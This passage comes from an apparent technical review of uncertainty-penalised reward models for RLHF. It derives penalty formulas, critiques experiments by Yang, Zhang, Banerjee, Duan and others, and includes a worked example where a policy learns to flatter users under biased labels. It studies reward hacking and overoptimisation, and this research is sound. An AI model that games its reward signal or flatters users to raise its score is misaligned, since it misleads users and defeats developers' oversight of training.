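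With a Gaussian posterior, the standard-deviation penalty replaces the mean with a lower quantile. At k = 1, the true reward has an 84 per cent probability of exceeding the penalised score. Here k has no units, so doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. Under the variance penalty, k must be rescaled whenever rewards are rescaled before training. For example, doubling every reward quadruples the penalty, so k must be halved to keep the same ranking.

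The worst-member rule behaves much like a standard-deviation penalty. If the members' scores are independent draws from a Gaussian, the lowest of three is on average 0.85σ below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16σ and the lowest of ten 1.54σ. These are the figures for the optimizer's curse with the sign reversed. So adding members makes the rule stricter, even if σ stays the same.

The rules can disagree about responses A and B:

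| Rule | A: 2 ± 0.5 | B: 3 ± 1.5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 3.00 | B |
| Standard-deviation penalty, k = 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | tie |
| Worst of three members, on average | 1.58 | 1.73 | B |
| Worst of five members, on average | 1.42 | 1.26 | A |
| Variance penalty, k = 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 | A |
| Variance penalty, k = 0.25 | 1.94 | 2.44 | B |

### An adversary with a KL cost

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the variance penalty and the worst-member rule from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who replaces the posterior p over a response's reward r with another distribution Q, to make the average reward as low as possible. The adversary pays β for each nat of KL divergence between Q and p, so the penalised reward is the minimum over Q of

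E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

To find it, let C be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and define Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β)/C. This is the posterior reweighted towards low rewards. Substituting p(r) = C · Q*(r) exp(r/β) into the KL divergence gives

KL(Q ‖ p) = KL(Q ‖ Q*) − E_Q[r]/β − log C

When this is multiplied by β and added to E_Q[r], the average rewards cancel, leaving β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C. The minimum is at Q = Q*, where the divergence is zero, so the penalised reward is

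−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

For a Gaussian posterior, the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula becomes

μ − σ²/(2β)

The adversary lowers the mean by σ²/β, and the KL term adds half of that back to the objective. This leaves a variance penalty of σ²/(2β), so k = 1/(2β). In the table, k = 1 corresponds to β = 0.5 and k = 0.25 to β = 2, and the choice switches from A to B at β = 1.

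Risk aversion leads to the same formula. Someone with utility −exp(−r/β) would be indifferent between the uncertain reward and a certain reward of −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]. The formula can therefore be used to guard either against low rewards under a trusted posterior or against errors in the posterior.

The penalised reward approaches the mean as β grows, because the adversary can change less, and approaches the lowest value that p allows as β shrinks to zero. For an ensemble, that lowest value is the worst member's score.

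The Gaussian formula is inaccurate at small β if the scores are not Gaussian. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with an ensemble of ten, in which eight members give a suspect response a high score and two give it a low one. If the scores are 3 and 0, the mean is 2.4 and the sample variance is 1.6. At β = 1, the exact formula gives 1.43 and the Gaussian one 1.60. At β = 0.1, they give 0.16 and −5.6, although no member scored the response below zero. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian formula for small ensembles, because a few members give poor estimates of anything beyond the variance. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 per cent.

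### Where the plus sign comes from

Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula that rewards uncertainty. They use a framework known as control as inference, which introduces an imaginary event, "this response is optimal", and gives it probability exp(r/β). Averaging over the posterior and converting back to a reward gives

β log E_p[exp(r/β)]

which for a Gaussian is μ + σ²/(2β). At β = 0.5, response A would score 2.25 and response B 5.25.

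They call this the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model under that assumption about the event's probability, when robustness is not a concern. The plus sign depends on that assumption. The usual objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence, is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the posterior replaces r with its mean, μ. A risk-neutral Bayesian would therefore neither add nor subtract an uncertainty term. The plus sign appears because the framework averages exp(r/β), which gives most weight to cases where the reward turns out very high. Also, exp(r/β) is a probability only if r never exceeds zero. A Gaussian reward cannot satisfy this, and they acknowledge that the interpretation is then informal.

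A bonus for uncertainty makes sense when choosing which responses to show annotators next, because their verdicts on uncertain responses are more informative. The same bonus would amplify the optimizer's curse if it were used to choose which responses to give users.

### Using one β for two purposes

In the adversary's problem, β is the price of changing the reward distribution. In reinforcement learning, it is the price of moving the policy away from the reference. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal, and the optimal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times

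exp(μ/β − σ²/(2β²))

Halving β doubles the mean's contribution and quadruples the variance's. At β = 0.5, the unpenalised reward multiplies the odds of B over A by 7.4, while the penalised reward divides them by 7.4. Weakening the KL penalty on the policy therefore automatically makes the objective more averse to uncertainty.

This may be convenient, but it assumes that the two coefficients should change together. Suppose a developer learns that the reward model's error bars are much too narrow on a new kind of prompt. The developer now has reason to fear the adversary more, but has learned nothing about whether the policy writes worse when it leaves the reference. The researchers acknowledge that the coefficients play different roles and need not be equal, and they allow a coefficient of cβ for the adversary. Their "principled default" of 1/(2β) sets c to 1 for simplicity. This removes a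 setting the developer would otherwise tune, but the theory gives no reason to prefer c = 1 to c = 10.

Fixing the coefficient also makes the scale of the error bars more important. If every standard deviation is twice as large as it should be, tuning a free k can compensate, but fixing k at 1/(2β) makes every penalty four times too large. In the *RewardUQ* experiments, the best λ ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 across starting models, which changes the variance, and therefore the penalty, a hundredfold in directions that the data do not constrain.

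Hahami and colleagues accept that the method needs calibrated variances. They suggest training reward models on stated confidence as well as choices, because ordinary labels do not distinguish a 51 per cent preference from a 99 per cent one. Such labels would help most on responses similar to the training data.

### Rewards that rise without limit

The standard-deviation and variance penalties behave very differently as a response moves further from the data. In the one-weight reward model, a response that cites z sources has a mean reward of 0.897z and a standard deviation of 0.572z. The standard-deviation penalty gives

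(0.897 − 0.572k)z

No value of k favours a moderate number of sources. If k is below 1.57, the penalised reward keeps rising as sources are added, so the optimiser will add as many as it can, while if k is above 1.57, the best number is zero.

The variance penalty gives 0.897z − 0.327kz², which rises and then falls. With k = 1, it peaks at z = 1.37, so the best whole number of sources is one. With k = 1/(2β), it peaks at z = 2.74β.

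The difference arises because the mean and standard deviation grow in proportion to z, while the variance grows in proportion to z². A standard-deviation penalty can also stop the rise if the standard deviation eventually outgrows the mean, as it does in Kristiadi and colleagues' model with infinitely many features.

However, a variance penalty doesn't guarantee that the optimiser stays near the data. In the earlier case with 10,000 comparisons, where the weight is 1.39 ± 0.025, the variance-penalised objective with k = 1 peaks at about 1,100 sources, even though no comparison involved a difference of more than one source.

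### Errors that all responses share

Uncertainty about the unknown constant for each prompt widens every error bar but has no bearing on which response is best.

Suppose it adds a variance of 4 to both A and B, independently of their other errors. A variance penalty then lowers both scores by a further 4k, which changes neither the ranking nor the solution of KL-penalised training. A standard-deviation penalty, however, breaks the earlier tie in favour of B because of uncertainty that is irrelevant to the choice. The standard deviations rise from 0.5 and 1.5 to 2.06 and 2.50, so subtracting one standard deviation gives −0.06 for A and 0.50 for B.

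The worst-member rule has a similar problem if each ensemble member has its own additive constant. Suppose one member scores A at 2 and B at 3, and another scores A at 3 and B at 1. The lowest scores are 2 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. Adding 10 to both of the second member's scores changes none of its predicted preferences, but the lowest scores become 2 for A and 3 for B, so B wins and the second member no longer has any influence.

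Even the variance penalty can fail if the shared error is not the same for every response. In the one-weight model, going from 100 to 101 citations raises the reward's mean by 0.897 and its variance by 65.7, so with k = 1 the penalty also rises by 65.7. Yet the difference between the two rewards has a variance of only 0.327, because both depend on the same uncertain weight.

Penalising the uncertainty of the difference in reward between a response and a reference response to the same prompt avoids these problems. In the linearised model, the variance formula then uses the difference between the two responses' gradients, as described earlier. Any constant shared by all responses to the prompt cancels under either penalty. If the response with 100 citations is the reference, the one with 101 gains 0.897 in expected reward and loses 0.327 to the penalty, so it scores higher.

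The optimum depends on the reference, though. With k = 1, the penalised reward peaks at 101.37 citations when the reference has 100 citations and at 1.37 when it has none. The penalty keeps the optimiser close to the reference in directions where the reward is uncertain, so the reference should be a response the developer would be content to keep, such as a typical one from the reference policy.

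### Penalising the policy as a whole

A policy produces many responses, and the errors in their estimated rewards can cancel or reinforce each other. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) therefore maximise the policy's average estimated reward while keeping the variance of its estimated gain over the reference policy below a limit. This variance is dᵀΣd, where d is the vector of changes in response probabilities relative to the reference policy and Σ is the covariance matrix of the reward errors.

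They prove that, with a suitably scaled limit, the policy's chance of ending up worse than the reference is no higher with this method than with an ordinary limit on the squared length of d. Their example has three responses, and the worst one has the noisiest estimate. Ignoring the noise gave a 39 per cent chance of doing worse than picking at random, and accounting for it reduced the chance to 0.15 per cent.

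Variance weighting lowers risk without necessarily raising the reward. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, an earlier version of the work, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) simulated 1,000 responses whose error variances ranged from 3 to 100. The weighting left the average true reward practically unchanged (4.644 with it, 4.643 without) but reduced its standard deviation across simulations from 0.13 to 0.04. When the variances ranged only from 70 to 100, the standard deviation barely changed, because the weighting treated almost all responses alike.

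The probability changes in d sum to zero for each prompt, so a shared constant would cancel in dᵀΣd if Σ included the covariances between responses. Banerjee and colleagues assume independent errors, which makes Σ diagonal, so the constant does not cancel. In the length-and-facts example, suppose a policy replaces the reference response with one that has an extra unit of length half the time, and with one that has an extra fact the other half. Each change in reward has a standard deviation of 0.71, but the average gain has a standard deviation of only 0.05 because the data determine the sum of the two weights well. With independent errors, the formula would give 0.50.

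For training, they use a KL penalty weighted by each response's variance. Their stated solution makes the probability of a response proportional to its reference probability times exp(R/(βσ²)), where R is the estimated reward. This cannot be right, because it depends on the arbitrary constant added to all of a prompt's rewards. At β = 1, the exponents for A and B are 8 and 1.3, which favours A. Subtracting 4 from both rewards changes the exponents to −8 and −0.4, which favours B. The correct solution replaces R with R − ν, where ν makes the probabilities for the prompt add to one. With ordinary KL, ν would cancel, but here it is divided by a different variance for each response. The training algorithm optimises the penalised objective directly, so the mistake does not affect it.

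### Pessimism in offline optimisation

The same ideas appear in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from a fixed set of recorded decisions and cannot try new ones. Optimising a reward model is similar, because the comparisons are fixed while the optimiser searches for new responses. Hahami and colleagues point out that offline reinforcement learning usually also involves uncertainty about how actions change the environment. When a language model writes text, each action just adds a known word to the text, so only the reward is uncertain.

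The standard argument for pessimism in this field does not need a posterior, only a bound on the errors. Let R(y) be the estimated reward of response y, r(y) its true reward, and b(y) a number that the error never exceeds. If ŷ is the response with the highest value of R − b, then for any other response y

r(ŷ) ≥ R(ŷ) − b(ŷ) ≥ R(y) − b(y) ≥ r(y) − 2b(y)

So if a good response's reward is known to within 0.1, the chosen response is at most 0.2 worse. Maximising R alone guarantees only r(ŷ) ≥ r(y) − b(y) − b(ŷ), which includes the possible error on the chosen response. That error may be very large, since optimisation tends to select overrated responses. In 2021, Jin, Yang and Wang proved guarantees of the pessimistic kind for multi-step decisions.

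This is a better reason for a penalty than a general preference for certainty, and it supports subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance. But the bound must hold for every response the optimiser could choose. Subtracting k posterior standard deviations gives such a bound only if the model and prior are adequate far from the data. The ReLU unit that outputs zero on all negative inputs has an error bar of zero there, so no value of k would make it wide enough.

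Conservative objective models, which Trabucco and colleagues proposed in 2021, make a model conservative through training rather than by estimating its uncertainty. During training, they search for inputs that the current model scores highly, then add a term to the loss that lowers the scores of those inputs and raises the scores of the training examples. The penalty therefore applies to the inputs an optimiser would reach, and training can change the model's features for overrated inputs as well as their scores. For a reward model, this would mean generating responses by optimisation throughout training, which takes a lot of compute. It would also lower the scores of good new responses along with bad ones, because the method cannot distinguish them without labels.

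## Experiments with penalised reward models

In the experiments below, researchers optimise a language model against a penalised reward, then measure its responses with a score or a judge that the optimiser did not use. Most of the experiments follow Gao and colleagues' design, in which a larger gold model stands in for human judgement. Only some take the error bar from a posterior over the reward model's weights.

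### Ensembles before weight posteriors

Gleave and Irving (2022) trained an ensemble of reward models from one pretrained language model, giving each a different random final layer and resample of the comparisons. They hoped that disagreement between the models would make reinforcement learning more cautious and show which comparisons to label next. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement was only weakly correlated with actual error. Choosing comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too alike because they all came from the same pretrained model.

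Coste and colleagues (2024) had better results with ensembles whose members they fine-tuned separately. They made the task harder by flipping a quarter of the training labels. Under best-of-n, the worst-member rule and the variance penalty almost eliminated overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, both rules reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering gold reward.

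Full ensembles take a lot of compute, so others tried ensembles that need less. Yang and colleagues cite work in which ensembles of LoRA adapters did about as well as full ensembles under best-of-n sampling, while ensembles that differed only in the last layer helped little.

### Laplace-LoRA under best-of-n

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of a weight posterior, in a workshop paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Coste was a co-author, and the design is close to his. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of small open language models, fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions with example answers. It wrote two responses to each training prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model marked the better one. The gold model came from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback, and was trained on human preferences.

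The proxy was a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, a hundredth of the gold model's size, trained on those labels with rank-8 LoRA adapters. Laplace-LoRA then approximated the posterior over the adapter weights with a Gaussian, which gave each response a reward estimate and an error bar. For the test, the policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 further prompts, and best-of-n sampling selected among them using either the unpenalised reward or a penalised one.

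One pool of responses is enough to estimate the result for every n. Sort the N responses to a prompt by the score used for selection, from lowest to highest. The response in position i wins a random draw of n if the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 below it, which has probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives an unbiased estimate for the prompt. The top response has weight n/N, so it counts for half of the estimate at n = 6,250 and for all of it at n = 12,500. The far end of the curve, where overoptimisation shows, therefore depends on only about a thousand responses, one per prompt.

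With the plain reward, the gold score eventually fell as n grew. Both penalties reduced this decline. Yang and colleagues found little difference between them, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance penalty at small KL. They plot normalised scores for k = 1, 3, 5 and 10 but give no table, so the exact size of the benefit is hard to determine.

The KL formula for best-of-n depends only on n, so comparing the plain and penalised rewards at the same n also compares them at equal KL from the reference policy. The penalised reward's better gold score at large n must therefore come from choosing better responses, not from staying closer to the reference.

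Yang and colleagues also point out that the penalty grew with n, and take this as a sign that the error bars work as intended. This is weak evidence, because in the one-weight reward model a higher reward always brings a larger standard-deviation penalty, yet when k is small the penalty doesn't change the ranking of the responses. Checking whether a penalty falls on the right responses requires the gold scores.

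With k as high as 30, gold reward fell more under the standard-deviation penalty than under the variance penalty. This may just reflect the units. If a typical standard deviation is 0.3, then at k = 30 the standard-deviation penalty subtracts 9 and the variance penalty subtracts only 2.7.

The prior is hard to assess, partly because Yang and colleagues do not report the value of λ or how they chose it. They also trained the adapters with a weight decay of zero, so the Gaussian is centred on weights found without a prior, even though its covariance includes λ. Their printed covariance formula has the same reversed sign noted earlier in Daxberger and colleagues' formula.

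### Posterior and ensemble together

Yang and colleagues also trained several proxies with different random seeds and applied Laplace-LoRA to each. The plain ensemble did much better than a single proxy, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further.

Their formula for the combination leaves out some of the uncertainty. It treats the members' errors as independent, so the average of m rewards with variances Λ₁, …, Λₘ has variance

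(Λ₁ + … + Λₘ)/m²

The combined method's formula leaves out disagreement between the members' mean rewards. Suppose the two reward models from an earlier section, one of which rewards only length and the other only facts, predict gains of 2 ± 0.1 and 0 ± 0.1 for a padded response. The formula gives 1 ± 0.07, whereas an equal mixture of the two Gaussians gives 1 ± 1. Coste and colleagues used this disagreement, and including it in the combined method might have helped more.

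In their conclusion, Yang and colleagues claim that the method also works in reinforcement learning, where they say it reached the highest gold reward without a KL penalty. No result in the paper or its appendices supports this. Their evidence for the method covers only best-of-n, and the only reinforcement-learning figure shows overoptimisation of an ordinary proxy. The main text of an earlier version also reports only best-of-n and doesn't include the claim, so they may be referring to an experiment they never published.

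### A last-layer penalty in reinforcement learning

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, did test a penalty in reinforcement learning. Their method needs only the features that feed the reward model's linear head. If z is the feature vector of a response, its uncertainty is proportional to √(zᵀM⁻¹z), with

M = λI + Σ (z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ)

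where z₁ and z₂ are the features of the two responses in a training comparison. This resembles the last-layer Laplace approximation, but the Laplace Hessian is built from the differences d = z₁ − z₂. With t = z₁ + z₂, the term in brackets equals ½ddᵀ + ½ttᵀ. Preferences are informative only about d, so the ttᵀ part makes the model appear to know more than it does. M⁻¹ would be the correct posterior covariance if annotators had given each response its own numerical score, with a noise variance of 1.

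This can make the error bars far too narrow. Suppose each of 100 comparisons is between two responses of length 3, one containing a fact and the other none, so there is no information about the value of length. With λ = 1, the Laplace standard deviation for one extra unit of length is 1, the same as under the prior, while M⁻¹ gives 0.033 before scaling. Zhang and colleagues give a theorem that bounds the error in a single reward by this uncertainty plus a constant. The theorem must need a further assumption, because comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for every prompt.

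Their training method, AdvPO, penalises the policy as a whole. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus the average features of a set of reference responses, such as the ones annotators preferred. AdvPO considers every set of head weights w with (w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) ≤ B, and assumes whichever makes the policy look worst against the references. The policy's average gain is then

gᵀŵ − √(B · gᵀM⁻¹g)

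By the triangle inequality, this penalty is never larger than the average of separate penalties on each response. Unlike Banerjee and colleagues' method in the previous section, it keeps the correlations between responses, so errors that cancel across the policy's output do not add to the penalty.

### Detecting overoptimisation during training

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the uncertainty rises when the proxy becomes inaccurate. The policy and proxy were LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters, and the gold models had 13 billion. They used two public datasets: about 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic and a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. They deliberately mislabelled 30 per cent of the training pairs. They then trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for this, and set the KL penalty to zero to provoke severe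 overoptimisation.

The table gives the correlation between the uncertainty and the gap between proxy and gold rewards during training.

| Uncertainty estimate | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer features, one 7B model | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Ensemble of three 7B models | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Ensemble of three 3B models | 0.79 | −0.59 |

Using five small models instead of three did not fix the problem on summaries. The high last-layer correlations almost certainly compare averages over many responses at successive stages of training. Anything that rises steadily during training, including the number of steps, would correlate strongly with a growing gap. A conservative optimiser must identify which responses are overrated at a given stage, and these correlations do not measure how well it could do so.

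They also tried a Gaussian process on the same features, fitted to 2,000 training points. It did about as well as the simpler estimate on dialogues. But on summaries its uncertainty rose early in training, when the proxy and gold rewards still agreed, so they preferred the simpler estimate.

Under ordinary PPO, the gold reward rose and then fell on both datasets. Under AdvPO, the gold reward stayed high, the average uncertainty stayed level, and the policy remained much closer to the reference. Because the ordinary PPO run had no KL penalty, this experiment can't show whether AdvPO does better than a plain KL penalty that keeps the policy equally close to the reference.

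### Judgements by GPT-4 and people

For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model on human preferences and gave the policies a small KL penalty. GPT-4 compared pairs of responses in both orders, and three people voted where its results conflicted or were tied. The table shows how often AdvPO's response won, tied or lost on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts.

| Opponent | Dialogues: win / tie / loss (%) | Summaries: win / tie / loss (%) |
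|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 36 / 40 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Same uncertainty, penalty on each response | 36 / 40 / 25 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3B models | 43 / 27 / 31 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| Ensemble of three 7B models | 29 / 49 / 22 | 60 / 7 / 33 |
| Ensemble of five LoRA adapters | 66 / 16 / 19 | 84 / 0 / 16 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 37 / 33 / 31 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

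AdvPO beat every method it was compared with on both datasets, including an ensemble with three times as many parameters. However, much of its advantage on summaries seems to come from the reference responses. Its lead over PPO shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO also used them, and AdvPO with references beat AdvPO without them by 57 points. Against PPO with references, AdvPO won 71 comparisons and lost 50 on dialogues, and won 55 and lost 39 on summaries. If the two methods were equally good, margins at least this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time for dialogues and 12 per cent for summaries.

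The penalty on each response is a simpler test of the uncertainty estimate, because neither the penalised method nor PPO uses references. The penalised method beat PPO by 34 per cent to 27 on dialogues, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On summaries it won by 50 per cent to 30, which is probably too large a difference to be chance.

The rules for choosing the final policy also favoured AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts. This was presumably the proxy's reward, since the experiment had no gold model. The proxy's reward keeps rising during overoptimisation, so this rule would tend to pick an overoptimised policy. For AdvPO, they looked for a checkpoint with high reward where uncertainty was not still rising. Ordinary PPO with AdvPO's rule would have been a useful control and might have closed part of the gap.

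Subtracting a penalty changes the scale of the rewards, which in PPO acts much like changing the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescaled the penalised rewards to their original size. Without this correction, a penalty could appear to prevent overoptimisation merely because the policy learns more slowly.

### A variance-weighted KL penalty at equal KL

Banerjee and Gopalan compared policies trained with and without uncertainty at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, which they matched by adjusting the penalties. The AdvPO experiments lack this comparison. Banerjee and Gopalan estimated uncertainty with an ensemble rather than a weight posterior, using ten linear heads on one frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, all trained on about 50,000 comparisons. As in other ensembles of this kind, the heads probably disagree partly because they started from different random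 weights.

The policy was GPT-2, which continued the openings of film reviews with at most ten tokens. For each head they trained four policies with ordinary PPO and four with the reward

r − βσ log(π/π₀)

where r is the head's reward, σ the spread across heads, and π and π₀ the probabilities of the response under the policy and the reference. Unlike the penalties discussed earlier, this one does not lower the reward of every uncertain response. It applies only to responses that the policy has made more likely, and it raises the reward of those that the policy has made less likely.

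An 8-billion-parameter reward model then judged the 40 policies of each kind.

| Policy | Mean reward | Variance across policies |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.060 |
| Variance-weighted PPO | 0.22 | 0.012 |

The weighting made the results much more consistent but lost four-fifths of the improvement. Banerjee and Gopalan describe this as trading reward for lower risk. According to their theory, the weighting should reduce the chance of ending up worse than the reference, but the results do not show this. If rewards across policies are roughly Gaussian, about 39 per cent of the variance-weighted policies fall below the reference's mean, compared with 27 per cent of the ordinary PPO policies. The weighted policies are safer only further down the tail, where one in twenty would score below about 0.04, compared with −0.06 for ordinary PPO.

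The experiment is small, uses very short responses, and does not optimise the policies enough for the average gold reward to drop below its starting value, so it provides little evidence about overoptimisation. It does show that lower variance is not by itself a sign of better optimisation, because a policy that never changed from the reference policy would have the lowest variance.

In the 2025 follow-up, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies of each kind and added two larger models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. For these they replaced the ensemble with a language model, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, prompted to rate the aesthetic value of a text as a range from a to b, with a wider range where people would disagree more. The training reward was a random draw from this range, with variance (b − a)²/12, and the true reward was the midpoint.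 The variance-weighted policies again had consistently lower variance.

This design leaves out the errors that matter most for overoptimisation. The training reward is the true reward plus zero-mean noise, so it does not systematically overrate any kind of response. An optimiser could also remove the noise by using the midpoint.

In the printed algorithm, the ordinary version subtracts log(π/π₀) and the weighted version subtracts σ² log(π/π₀). On a scale of 1 to 100, a range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which would make the KL penalty 33 times as strong. Unless the code rescales the penalty, the stronger pull towards the reference could also explain the lower variance, even if knowing which scores are uncertain doesn't help.

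### Bayesian reward models without a posterior penalty

A method can be called Bayesian without deriving its penalty from a weight posterior. One baseline in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), Bayesian Reward Model Ensembles, trains one network with several reward heads, using an additional squared-error phase. During PPO, it uses the lowest head's reward to temper the main one, which in practice is close to the worst-member rule.

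*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses a posterior over the last layer's weights but does not subtract the posterior's spread from the reward. Its model, BNRM, calculates the reward as θᵀφ, where θ describes how strongly a response shows each of a set of factors and φ contains the weight of each factor. All entries are non-negative, and the priors favour values near zero. The language model outputs a distribution for θ, and variational inference fits the posterior over φ.

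The prior is supposed to switch off factors that predict preferences only by accident. This would improve the score instead of indicating that it is unreliable. If this works, the result would be closer to the idealised case of Aouad and colleagues, where a good posterior mean makes a penalty unnecessary.

Duan and colleagues report that, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 comparisons, BNRM raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 68.8 to 74.2 per cent and the RewardBench average from 64.5 to 72.5. An ordinary ensemble reached 69.9 and 65.2 on the same two measures. On a test set where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, BNRM reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.49 to 0.12. They also report that, under best-of-n sampling, an ordinary reward model was overoptimised as KL grew, while BNRM stayed in line with the gold reward.

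The reinforcement learning results for BNRM are less convincing. The BNRM paper reports that PPO on 20,000 prompts raised the average score of two 8-billion-parameter Llama models across eight standard benchmarks, from 62.8 to 75.0 for one and from 55.7 to 62.3 for the other. The averages after training with BNRM match the individual benchmark scores, but the averages before PPO do not. The individual scores before PPO average 67.5 and 62.1, so the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points, not 12.2 and 6.6. With the averages corrected, four of the five other reward models did better than BNRM on the second Llama model.

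Two benchmarks, on trivia and reading comprehension, account for 7.0 of the 7.5 points gained on the first model. The trivia score rose by 39 points. PPO on 20,000 general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model so many facts, so a change in how it formats its answers may explain much of the rise.

GPT-4.1 rated the trained model's answer better than the original model's in 50 per cent of comparisons and worse in 22 per cent. Two human experts judged 50 pairs and, on average, preferred the trained model's answer in 51 per cent and the original's in 31 per cent. These results suggest that training helped, but they do not show that BNRM is a better target for PPO than an ordinary reward model, because the original model had no PPO training.

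### What the penalty has to beat

A developer who tunes k by the gold score could also use that score to decide when to stop optimising. Experiments should therefore compare the penalised reward with the peak of the ordinary one, not only with its value after overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n is d(α − βd). With illustrative constants α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about n = 1,400, and falls to 1.22 at n = 12,500. A penalty that kept it at 1.25 up to n = 12,500 would remove the overoptimisation from the graph, but the responses would be no better than those from stopping at 1,400, and would take nine times as many samples.

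Yang and colleagues report gold curves for a range of k but give no rule for choosing k without them. Zhang and colleagues chose B in a way that is closer to what a developer could do in practice. They tried four values and chose one that kept the uncertainty stable late in training while reaching a high validation reward, so they needed no gold score in the experiment on human preferences.

Synthetic gold scores may also make penalties look more effective than they would be in practice. The proxy learns from the gold model's own choices, with at most some random mislabelling, so more data would remove most of its errors unless the proxy is too small to represent the gold model. A weight posterior or an ensemble is meant to capture errors that come from limited data. The experiments leave out biases that human annotators share, which neither method can detect.

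Tasks with checkable answers do not need a synthetic gold model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from the reward and tests best-of-n on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of reasoning tasks. It also tests selection by the uncertainty estimate alone, which is a useful control for every method in this section because a penalty may help simply by favouring typical responses, regardless of how reliable the reward model is on them.

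The size of the models also limits the conclusions. The largest policies in these experiments have 8 billion parameters, and the clearest result for a weight posterior comes from a proxy with only 70 million. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies overoptimise less, so a penalty may have less to correct in a large reward model. Methods that depend on a linear head also don't apply directly to the generative reward models that StepFun and DeepSeek describe.

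## Whether the uncertainty estimate survives optimisation against it

A penalised reward makes the error bar part of the target. An optimiser that maximises μ − kσ will find responses whose σ is misleadingly small as well as responses whose μ is misleadingly high. The case for penalising uncertainty therefore needs four premises:

- Where the reward model overrates a response, its posterior is wide.
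- Search does not find overrated responses with a narrow posterior.
- The penalty has the right size.
- The penalty does not discard too many good responses.

The experiments in the previous section tested all four at once, on small models and with limited optimisation. Each could fail separately.

### A bias that more data make worse

A posterior narrows as comparisons accumulate, whether or not the annotators are right. Suppose that z in the one-weight reward model counts compliments to the user, and that a compliment adds nothing to the true quality of a response. In every comparison, one response has one more compliment than the other, and annotators choose the more flattering response 80 per cent of the time. With λ = 1, the Laplace approximation gives:

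| Comparisons | Weight | s.d. | k that cancels the bias | Best number of compliments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.31 | 0.24 | 5.5 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1.38 | 0.079 | 18 | 111 |
| 10,000 | 1.39 | 0.025 | 55 | 1,110 |

The fourth column shows how many standard deviations one would have to subtract to bring the estimated value of a flattering response back to its true value of zero. This number grows roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. The last column gives the optimum under a variance penalty with k = 1, and shows that the conservative optimiser flatters more as the developer collects more biased labels.

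The posterior correctly describes how these annotators choose, and held-out comparisons from the same annotators would confirm it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified model. It argues that the reward model must be reliable on the outputs that optimisation selects, as well as accurate on held-out comparisons.

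A posterior over weights is conditional on the training procedure. An estimate of how well a reward model captures what people value should also include uncertainty about that procedure, including the choice of annotators, the use of quick pairwise choices and the architecture. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the taste for compliments is pure bias. The weight is then 1.39 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so its mean is 1.11 and its standard deviation is 0.55. This is 22 times the standard deviation in the last row of the table, and further comparisons of the same kind don't reduce it. The variance-penalised reward now peaks at 1.8 compliments instead of 1,110. But the 20 per cent is the developer's own judgement, and developers can only include this possibility if they already suspect flattery.

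A KL penalty limits flattery even when the uncertainty estimate does not flag it. Suppose the number of compliments in the reference policy's responses follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.5. The exact solution for KL-penalised training multiplies the probability of z compliments by exp(1.39z/β) and renormalises, which gives a Poisson distribution with mean 0.5 × exp(1.39/β). The mean is 2 at β = 1 and 8 at β = 0.5. The KL penalty still allows a fourfold increase in compliments at β = 1, but it limits the damage, which is a good reason to keep it alongside an uncertainty penalty.

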